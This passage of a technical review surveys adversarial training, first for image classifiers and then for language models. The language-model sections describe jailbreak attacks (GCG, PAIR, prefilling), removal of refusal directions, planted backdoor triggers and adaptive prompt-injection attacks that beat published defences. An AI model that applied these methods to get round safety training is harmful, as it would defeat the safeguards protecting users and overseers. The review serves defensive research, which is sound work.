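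These theorems, like Tsipras and colleagues' proof, do not establish whether the same is true for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than real data.

### A better search over the same sets

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* provides evidence that much of the measured loss came from the search instead. The "max" strategy runs each attack to the end before comparing them, so no attack can build on another's result. The paper's method, multi steepest descent, compares them at every step. It takes one trial step for each norm from the current perturbation, brings each result back into that norm's set, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The table gives results for CIFAR-10.

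| Training | Clean | l-infinity 0.03 | l2 0.5 | l1 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The combined network reached 47.0% accuracy against all three norms, less than four points below what the network trained only on l-infinity attacks achieved against those attacks alone. The three kinds of robustness are therefore largely compatible on CIFAR-10 at these perturbation budgets, although clean accuracy was lower than with l2 training. On MNIST, multi steepest descent reached 58.4% against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for "max" training and 34.9% for "average" training.

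Multi steepest descent was also easier to tune than "max" training. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings tried for multi steepest descent gave more than 50% robust accuracy, while only 10% of those tried for "max" training gave more than 40%. If each separate attack always found the worst point in its own set, the "max" strategy would find the worst point across all the sets.

Researchers are still working on the conflict between norms. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train a separate copy of the network for each norm and sometimes another for clean images. Each copy can have its own learning rate and loss function. They keep a running average of the copies' weights, which becomes the final network, and from a certain point in training they periodically restart every copy from that average. They report a better balance between l-infinity and l2 robustness than earlier methods,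 but the designer must still list the norms.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls training on an assumed set of perturbations "inherently limited" for this reason. For example, in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used the "max" strategy to train a CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity changes, l2 changes, small warps and recolouring. Its accuracy was 21.4% when an attacker could choose among those four, but only 1.1% against a new attack outside those four.

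### A learned measure of distance

Laidlaw and colleagues' alternative is to define one large set containing everything that looks the same to a person. Since nobody can compute human perception exactly, they approximate it with a distance called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. It passes two images through a reference network and compares the network's internal activations. At each position in each layer, it rescales the activations to length one. It then adjusts for the size of the layer and joins all the results into one long vector φ(x). The perturbation set contains every image x′ for which

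$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

To check this measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each, in random order, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. With AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the reference network, the average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This is good evidence that the measure ranks kinds of attack sensibly, but a comparison of averages doesn't test how well it works for a particular image.

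The new measure changes the worst direction. For a small step δ, the attacker wants to raise the loss as much as possible while keeping the change in φ small. If g is the input gradient and J is the Jacobian of φ, the best step is proportional to

$$(J^\top J)^{-1}g.$$

Suppose the loss rises equally fast along two input directions, but φ responds ten times as strongly to the first. The attacker should then move a hundred times as far along the second. Calculating this step for a real network takes a lot of compute, so perceptual adversarial training uses a simpler search. It takes gradient steps to increase the loss minus a penalty, which applies once the LPIPS distance exceeds ε. The version used in training skips the final correction that would bring every image back within the bound.

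The reference network can be a fixed one such as AlexNet, or the network being trained, in which case the distance changes during training. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last column shows accuracy under the Lagrangian perceptual attack, a slower and stronger version of the search used in training.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | Warps | Recolouring | Any of the four | Perceptual attack |
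|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, max | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, but it did better against them combined than training on all four, and it took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it reached 32.5% accuracy against five attacks left out of training, compared with 12.3% for l2 training and 0.5% for l-infinity training. It was less accurate against some individual attacks, and a model trained specifically against l-infinity changes still did much better against them.

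The network had not been trained on these attacks, but they mostly fell inside its perturbation set. Nearly every image vulnerable to the l2 attack or the warps was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, as expected if the LPIPS set contains most of the others. The designer now makes one broad choice instead of several narrow ones, but must still pick a reference network and a bound. The LPIPS set still excludes visible changes that don't affect the true label, such as a sticker on an object.

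The network was also far from robust to the set of attacks it was trained against. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* notes that the AlexNet version was trained with a bound of 1 but kept only 9.8% accuracy under the stronger perceptual attack at half that bound. On ImageNet-100, the best perceptually trained network kept 2.4%. A wide set makes the worst point harder to find and harder to resist, so the set's width is a poor guide to how much protection training within it provides.

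Designers can learn a perturbation set from data instead of writing a formula for it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model on perturbed data and uses the range of changes the model can produce as the perturbation set. This method still requires examples of the relevant perturbations in advance.

### Keeping internal features steady

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* keeps an ordinary perturbation set S for training and asks when robustness will carry over to a larger set T. It divides the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. The variation of h over a set N is the largest distance between the features of any two images in N(x), averaged over the data:

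$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2\Big].$$

If the features change little anywhere in T, an attacker limited to T can't change the answer much. More precisely, suppose a change in the features alters g's output by at most σ times the size of that change, and a change in g's output alters the loss by at most ρ times the size of that change. Then the average worst-case loss over T is at most ρσV(h,T) higher than the average worst-case loss over S.

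The designer does not know T and so cannot measure V(h,T). The paper therefore assumes an expansion function s, which limits the variation over T in terms of the variation over S:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big).$$

This must hold for every feature extractor the training could produce, and s must approach zero as its input does. For a linear extractor, doubling the radius of a norm ball doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v works. The paper proves that an expansion function exists when T adds another norm ball to S, provided the extractor is linear and its strongest and weakest responses differ by no more than a fixed factor.

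A non-linear network need not satisfy this condition. If its features are constant throughout S and jump just outside it, no such function exists. In experiments on 315 saved versions of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over four larger sets. This result suggests that adversarial training does not produce extreme jumps at those budgets, but it does not extend the theorem to neural networks.

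Variation regularisation adds λV(h,S) to the adversarial training loss. For each image, the algorithm searches S for the two perturbed versions whose features are furthest apart. If S is a very small l2 ball, this penalises the largest singular value of the Jacobian of h. With a larger S, the penalty also depends on the curvature of h. Most of the paper's experiments treat the whole network as h, so the penalty applies to the class scores.

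For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with l2 changes of up to 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy under warps from 0.8% to 34.4%. Against a combination of the training attack, larger l2 changes, l-infinity changes, warps and recolouring, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. With l-infinity training, clean accuracy fell further, from 82.8% to 72.9%, while accuracy under the combined attacks rose from 2.5% to 12.6%.

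The penalty also helped perceptual training. At a bound of 1, it raised accuracy under the strong perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% and clean accuracy slightly, to 72.5%. Accuracy under the four other attacks combined rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

### Comparing the approaches on 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 trained defences on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. A defence's score on each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack. No defence had been trained on all the attacks in the test.

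The highest average score was 67.76, for a network trained on l-infinity, l2 and l1 changes with extra data. Without the extra data, the same method scored 63.54. A network trained only on l2 changes, with a million synthetic images, scored 65.44. Specifying more norms therefore had no clear advantage over specifying one and training on more data.

Perceptual training with variation regularisation had the highest worst-case score, 3.30, compared with 3.04 for perceptual training alone. Since the specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means that at least one attack left the defence with no more than 3.3% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The three defences with the best worst-case scores all had clean accuracies of only about 72%.

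Attacks that moved pixels instead of changing their values were the hardest to resist. No defence scored above 38.48 on average against elastic warps. In further experiments with perceptual training, running it for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and larger networks generally did worse than smaller ones. The choice of perturbation set still matters even with plenty of computation.

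### What a learner can do without knowing the set

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask whether a learning algorithm needs a description of the perturbation set. They let the algorithm query a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either confirms that no allowed change to the example causes an error or returns a change that does.

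They prove that a class of two-label classifiers is learnable in this way for every perturbation set if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class labels them all correctly.

For example, suppose each classifier labels numbers above its threshold "yes", and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining classifiers eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, an opponent can force mistakes forever, and the dimension is infinite.

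The simplest algorithm repeatedly runs the oracle's attack on each training example. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner treats the perturbed example as an ordinary mistake and updates the classifier. With 1,024 thresholds, at most ten attacks can succeed before the classifier resists every allowed change to every training example. With enough training examples, it will also resist most attacks on new examples from the same source.

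This version assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors under attack. Montasser and colleagues also give a version without that assumption, whose error is close to that of the best classifier in the class. The number of mistakes can still be impractically large. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has at most 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so the upper bound from the halving argument is 320 million mistakes.

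The oracle is the stronger assumption. It has to find an attack whenever one exists, which is generally infeasible. Montasser and colleagues also point out that its programmer still has to specify the set of attacks. The learner can train without being given this set only because it is built into the oracle.

With an imperfect attacker, they guarantee a low error rate only against future attacks by that same attacker, and only if it does not adapt. PGD used as a fixed attack would meet these conditions, but an attacker who studies the finished defence would not.

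They also consider a defender who faces a real attacker and updates the classifier after each successful attack, using the perturbed input and its correct label. The defender doesn't need a description of the set, and the theorem limits the total number of successful attacks, again using the Littlestone dimension. However, the defender has to notice each success and tolerate those that occur before the classifier improves.

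Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study a middle case in which the learner knows a family of perturbation sets but not which one the attacker will use. With a perfect attack oracle, a learner that knows the family can learn some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, which no algorithm can learn if the perturbation set may be anything.

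Thresholds on a line show why it helps to know the family of possible attacks. Suppose the learner knows that an attacker can move each number up or down by the same maximum distance, but not what that distance is. It can put the threshold halfway between the highest "no" example and the lowest "yes" example. If any threshold resists the attacks on the training data, this one does too, whatever the distance. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the distance, whereas Hou and Liu's threat-conditional network must be given the attacker's budget when it classifies an image.

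Lechner and colleagues also show that some classes can be learned without knowing the set or having access to an oracle, but only if the classifier is allowed to abstain (decline to answer).

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues removed the need for a perturbation set by letting the algorithm abstain. As Montasser and colleagues describe it, the algorithm receives labelled training examples from an ordinary source and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen in any way. The correct labels must come from some function in a class with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. This requirement is weaker than requiring finite Littlestone dimension, and thresholds on the real line satisfy it.

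The algorithm receives the whole test batch before it produces a classifier. This classifier rarely abstains on inputs from the ordinary source and makes few errors on the test batch. The guarantee covers changes of any size or kind, but it allows the classifier to abstain on most of the attacked inputs, so an attacker may still be able to prevent an answer.

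## Directions inside language models, from 2023

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Each layer in turn transforms these lists, and the values at any layer are the model's activations, or hidden state. An attacker who controls only the text must choose whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and an attacker cannot move between them in small steps. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

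Searching for attacks in embeddings takes far less computation than searching for them in text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with R2D2, which trains on text generated by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. Each R2D2 training example takes 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes. The paper's ten-step search over embeddings takes 10 of each.

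Since 2023, many defenders have searched for adversarial directions inside the model. Real attackers still mostly type text, so the value of training against these directions depends on whether robustness to changed activations carries over to changed text.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues let the training attack add a vector to each token's embedding, with an l2 length of at most 5 to 10% of the average embedding's size. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ to the request x most likely. Training then minimises

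$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta)+\log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta)-\log p(y_u \mid x_u),$$

where y is a refusal and the last term rewards good answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u. Without that term, a model could do well by refusing everything.

This perturbation set does not include the text attacks that matter in practice. It allows no extra tokens, and its budget is probably too small to turn one word's embedding into another's. The robustness gained in training therefore has to transfer to attacks outside the set, and much of it did. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request, succeeded against Zephyr-7B on 10% of requests after embedding training and on 40% after R2D2. It still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. CAPO, a variant of the method that compares the two answers' probabilities with those from the original model, stopped every attack on Phi-3-mini.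 But Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests, and no successes in 40 is consistent with a true success rate of about 7%.

A Gemma model fine-tuned in the same way but without perturbations did not become more robust, so the gain came from the perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value implies that they computed this correlation from four models.

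The paper reports using 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, which matches its figures for CAPO (553,000 passes against 165.6 million). It lists 234,000 passes for its main method, but 780 updates on 64 examples, at 20 passes per example, come to about a million, so the reduction for that method is closer to 166-fold.

Embedding training covers small changes around the prompts in the training set, and those prompts can be too uniform. Most harmful requests in the standard dataset are commands, so training on them in effect assumes that attackers will use commands too. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when commanded to, yet it answered a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own models.

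### Perturbing a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training, in the form proposed by Casper and colleagues, moves the perturbation deeper. Split the model into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an output. Training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This is the min-max objective of PGD training with δ added after f instead of before it. The argument for the change is that later layers represent concepts more compactly, so a small perturbation at the right layer may trigger a failure that only a rare input would otherwise trigger. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations to stand in for inputs that nobody has found yet, not to defend against attackers who edit activations. Some of the resulting hidden states may be impossible to produce with any input.

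Casper and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier against 18 attacks left out of training. Latent training produced a 68% larger improvement than training on perturbed images, measured by the area under the curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, its advantage over embedding training was only 1.1%. Results depended heavily on which layer was perturbed, and the best layer was near the end of the image network but was layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. They found no principled way to limit the size of the perturbations, because nobody can say what a change of a given size in the hidden activations means.

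Their attack pushes the model away from the right answer in any direction that raises the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead aim at a specific unwanted answer ỹ:

$$\min_{\delta_i} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

The model then learns to give the desired answer y despite that perturbation. This targeted form needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, but not of the prompts that would cause it. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own l2 budget, and also perturbed the embeddings. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. "Prefilled" means the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

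| Training | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilled | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, with R2D2 taking about 36 times as many as the combined method. Untargeted perturbations protected about as well as targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others. Sheshadri and colleagues also bypassed the trained Llama-3 model's refusals with a handwritten prompt that framed a harmful question as school history.

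### Removing one known direction

In refusal feature adversarial training, Yu and colleagues remove the model's refusal direction and train it to refuse anyway, instead of searching for an attack. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues re-estimate it every four updates from 32 prompts of each kind.

They chose the refusal direction because four quite different text attacks all moved activations roughly opposite to it. When they restored the refusal component to its usual value during an attack, the attacks almost stopped working, which is good evidence that the direction matters. They also claim that removing it approximates the worst possible perturbation, but the support for this is weaker. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, random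 directions are a poor substitute for a search for the worst one.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. The fourth column shows how often the model complied when the attacker removed its refusal direction, and the last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | – |
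| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding perturbations | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent perturbations | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
| Refusal direction removed | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

Yu and colleagues' method roughly matched embedding training against GCG, did best against PAIR, and did far better than the others when the attacker removed the direction used in its training. Latent training did best against GCG, but Yu and colleagues used an existing model from Sheshadri's group, so its training data differed. They report that R2D2 takes 1,700 times as much compute as their method, which is correct for forward passes alone. Counting both forward and backward passes, R2D2 takes about 1,000 times as much, and the embedding and latent methods take about nine times as much.

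Some GCG attacks still worked, often by getting the model to switch to Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had estimated the refusal direction from prompts in standard English, and suggest using more varied prompts.

### A cheaper search, July 2026

Latent training with an eight-step attack spends about two thirds of its computation on the attack. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduce the cost of both the attack and the defence. For the defence, they freeze the model and train only a small correction to the hidden state h at one layer:

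$$\Phi(h)=h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh).$$

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions. The correction replaces the component of h along each direction with a learned value and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training determines the directions, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

The search for the attack runs on a smaller copy of the model, and the resulting perturbation is applied to the full model. Each neuron in the feed-forward blocks is scored by its activation times its gradient, and the copy leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter. The defence depends heavily on which neurons are dropped and how many. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG's success rate against the defended model was 26% with no neurons dropped, 33% with the lowest-scoring quarter dropped, 89% with the lowest-scoring half dropped, and 95% with a random quarter dropped.

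He and colleagues tested classifiers only. These are their results for film reviews:

| Model | GCG success, latent training | GCG success, cheaper method | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving of 29.6% is modest, given that the success rate at least doubled in every case. The method may still suit developers who lack the resources to update a whole model, since it trains at most 0.02% of the parameters and cuts peak memory by more than half.

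The designer also has to decide which tokens to protect. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% of the time when it covered the last 20. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a perturbation at an unprotected position still reaches the output.

### When refusal has several directions

Suppose a designer has settled on r = (1, 0, 0) as the refusal direction, and a harmful request produces the activation h = (3, 1, 2). Removing the direction subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

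$$h-(r\cdot h)\,r=(3,1,2)-3\,(1,0,0)=(0,1,2).$$

Training now teaches the model to refuse at (0, 1, 2), where the first coordinate has been removed. The model can do this by refusing whenever the second coordinate exceeds 0.5. This rule gets a perfect training score because it works with or without the first coordinate. But if an attack lowers the second coordinate to zero, producing (3, 0, 2), the model complies. Training removed only the first coordinate, so it didn't teach the model to refuse when the second is removed.

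Recomputing the direction helps if the second coordinate has a different average for the harmful and harmless prompts in the sample. It cannot reveal a signal that appears only in prompts outside the sample, which may be why prompts in Italian and slang caused trouble.

Latent training covers small changes along every direction but can miss the large change along a single named direction that the other method covers. With an l2 budget of 1.5, it would cover the move to (3, 0, 2), which has length 1, but not the complete removal of the first coordinate, which has length 3. In Yu and colleagues' table, the latent model was likewise weak when the attacker removed the refusal direction.

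Real models seem to have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that make the model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions, though more of the directions were weak in the larger cones.

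Perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction often reduced the activations along a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that do not affect each other at any layer, and found several. Removing four or more of these together made Gemma-2-2B give harmful answers more often than removing the usual refusal direction did.

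These extra directions matter more if an attacker can exploit them without editing activations, so Wollschläger and colleagues optimised text suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, about as often as removing the direction itself. A defence built around one direction therefore leaves others that an attacker can exploit through text, although Wollschläger and colleagues did not test a model trained with Yu and colleagues' method.

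Training can also make refusal easier to remove. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B, though they had expected it to spread refusal over many. Two components accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and an embedding-trained model 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be chance, but the embedding-trained model was clearly harder to break.

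### Trying to spread refusal out

In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, a controlled study from November 2026, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein tested whether training can leave a model with no single direction whose removal would disable refusal. They penalised the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at every layer. If the averages are equal, their difference is zero and gives no direction to remove. Matching the averages alone made the model refuse more harmless requests, so they added a second penalty to keep its outputs close to the original model's.

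They then removed directions one at a time, estimating a new one after each removal, and counted how many it took before the refusal rate on harmful requests fell clearly below 30%.

| Test | Original model | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, last fifth of layers excluded from the search | 4 | 11 |
| Llama, all layers searched | more than 20 | 3 |
| Qwen, last fifth of layers excluded | 2 | 1 |

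Matching appears to succeed only in the first row, and the other two rows reverse that result. When the search covered all layers, it soon chose directions from the final ones, so matching had apparently moved the refusal signal to layers that the standard search does not cover. The second row also shows a weakness in the test, because the wider search failed to find a working set among 20 directions even though four were enough to break the original model. A more informative search, which optimised four directions together by gradient, left the original model refusing 31.2% of harmful requests and the matched one 22.2%, so matching gave no protection against a properly optimised attack.

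Merchan and colleagues ran refusal feature training on the same Llama model. The trained model broke after 9 or 12 removals, depending on the length of training, and the refusal rate of the version trained for less time stayed above 30% against every optimised set they tried. However, both versions refused more than 20% of harmless requests, compared with 7.8% for the original. All these figures come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one training run per method, so they are better evidence about the test than about large models.

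Two other defences that rely on internal directions have also done badly in re-tests. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 53.4% against JBShield's detector and up to 30.7% against its mitigation version, in settings where JBShield's developers had reported 0%. It also cites Schwinn and Geisler's re-test of circuit breakers, which train a model to divert harmful internal states before they produce an answer. Their attack succeeded 100% of the time on both released models, though it changed embeddings rather than text.

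### Hidden triggers

A backdoor planted during training changes a model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. The defender does not know the trigger, so ordinary adversarial training is unlikely to produce it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find without removing it.

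Latent training could help when the trigger is unknown, because perturbing the activations might set off the behaviour directly. Casper and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B, in which they had planted eight keywords that each produced a nonsensical string. With the same eight triggers, latent training removed the backdoors better than embedding training did when they used one dataset of conversations, and worse when they used another. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the backdoors.

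Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with the targeted form. They took five models that Rando and colleagues had trained to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a trigger keyword, and fine-tuned them to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent perturbations. They did not use the triggers during fine-tuning. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five models.

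| Trigger | Before, with trigger | Fine-tuning only, with trigger | Latent training, with trigger | Latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Fine-tuning alone left every score below zero and slightly strengthened the fifth backdoor. Latent training removed most of the effect, but answers still scored lower with the trigger than without it. The remaining gap was almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice".

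Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. They did not test it on those models, and their defender knew that the planted behaviour was to give harmful answers. They used a general collection of harmful text to set the search's target. Casper and colleagues' untargeted search had no such information about the nonsensical strings, which may partly explain its weaker results. With targeted latent training, the defender does not need to know the trigger but does need to know what kind of response it produces, so the search would have no target if a backdoor made a model do something its developers had never thought to forbid.

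## Language models trained on attack text, 2024 to 2026

Developers also train language models on attacks written as text. Recent work mostly concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. The danger is greatest for agents, models that can use software tools to send messages, edit files or make payments.

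Rando and colleagues pointed out that jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something harmful, offer no natural region to search. Prompt injection does offer one, because an agent's input has a trusted part, the user's request, and an untrusted part, the data that the agent retrieves to carry it out. The perturbation set is any text in the untrusted part, and the right response is whatever the model would have done without the attacker's text. A designer can specify both without knowing any attacks. The search is still hard because text is discrete.

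### Fixed templates

The first trained defences against prompt injection were trained without searching for attacks. Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and their colleagues developed three of them: StruQ in 2024, then SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains their common design. Untrusted data goes into its own message type, and the software that formats the messages prevents text from breaking out of it. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to take instructions only from the user's message.

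Meta-SecAlign makes its training examples from a public collection of requests, each with some accompanying data. It wraps a second, unrelated request in a fixed attack template and inserts it at the beginning or end of the first request's data. The undefended model generates the answers used for training, so nobody has to write or label them by hand. Its answer to the original request, without the injection, is the desired one, and its answer to the inserted request is the unwanted one. Training makes the desired answer more likely relative to the unwanted one.

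Training on attack text works very well against fixed test attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of six attack templates succeeded on 98.1% of test cases before Meta-SecAlign training and 1.8% afterwards. According to *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), SecAlign's developers also reported robustness to attacks stronger than the two simple types used in its training.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

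In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods chosen and tuned for each one. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the twelve defenses train the protected model on attacks: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning (RL), with a reward for each success, beat StruQ in every case tried. Using only text, the same method succeeded on 100% of harmful requests against circuit breakers, whereas Schwinn and Geisler's attack had changed embeddings. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time. A search that kept rewriting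 its injections raised the rate to 96%.

Several of the detectors among the twelve had also been trained. Three were small classifiers trained on known attacks. The search got past two of them more than 90% of the time and the third 71% of the time. A fourth detector, Data Sentinel, was trained with a min-max objective to prepare it for adaptive attackers, but an RL-trained attacker bypassed it in every trial.

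Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed or weak set of attacks fails for text, as it did for images, where only attacks optimised during training gave real robustness. Data Sentinel suggests that a min-max objective is not enough if its search for attacks is weak.

These results show that working attacks exist, but not how much effort they would take in practice, because the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computation. Even so, the automated attacks understated the weakness. On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 human entrants in a competition collectively broke all of them. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attack algorithms that succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

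### When a larger collection does not help

An RL-trained attacker can generate thousands of working attacks to train on, but a model trained on them can remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on fixed attacks plus attacks generated by RL-Hammer, a published RL attacker. The generated attacks clustered around two templates, and one family of attacks left out of training succeeded 30.7% of the time against the trained model.

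The rise is measured from 25.7%, the success rate against the model with no adversarial training, although Damianakis and Psounis present it as the effect of adding generated attacks to an existing training set. For this family, training made the model more vulnerable. It did lower the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and an adaptive search succeeded in 16 of 40 test cases instead of 23. Training also reduced the share of tasks completed with no attack present from 61.9% to 49.5%.

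The attacks cluster because the attacker is rewarded for each success but not for novelty. An attacker that finds one effective way to redirect the model can get the full reward by using it on every task. RL-Hammer and a rival, PISmith, both have measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the attacker could satisfy theirs by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

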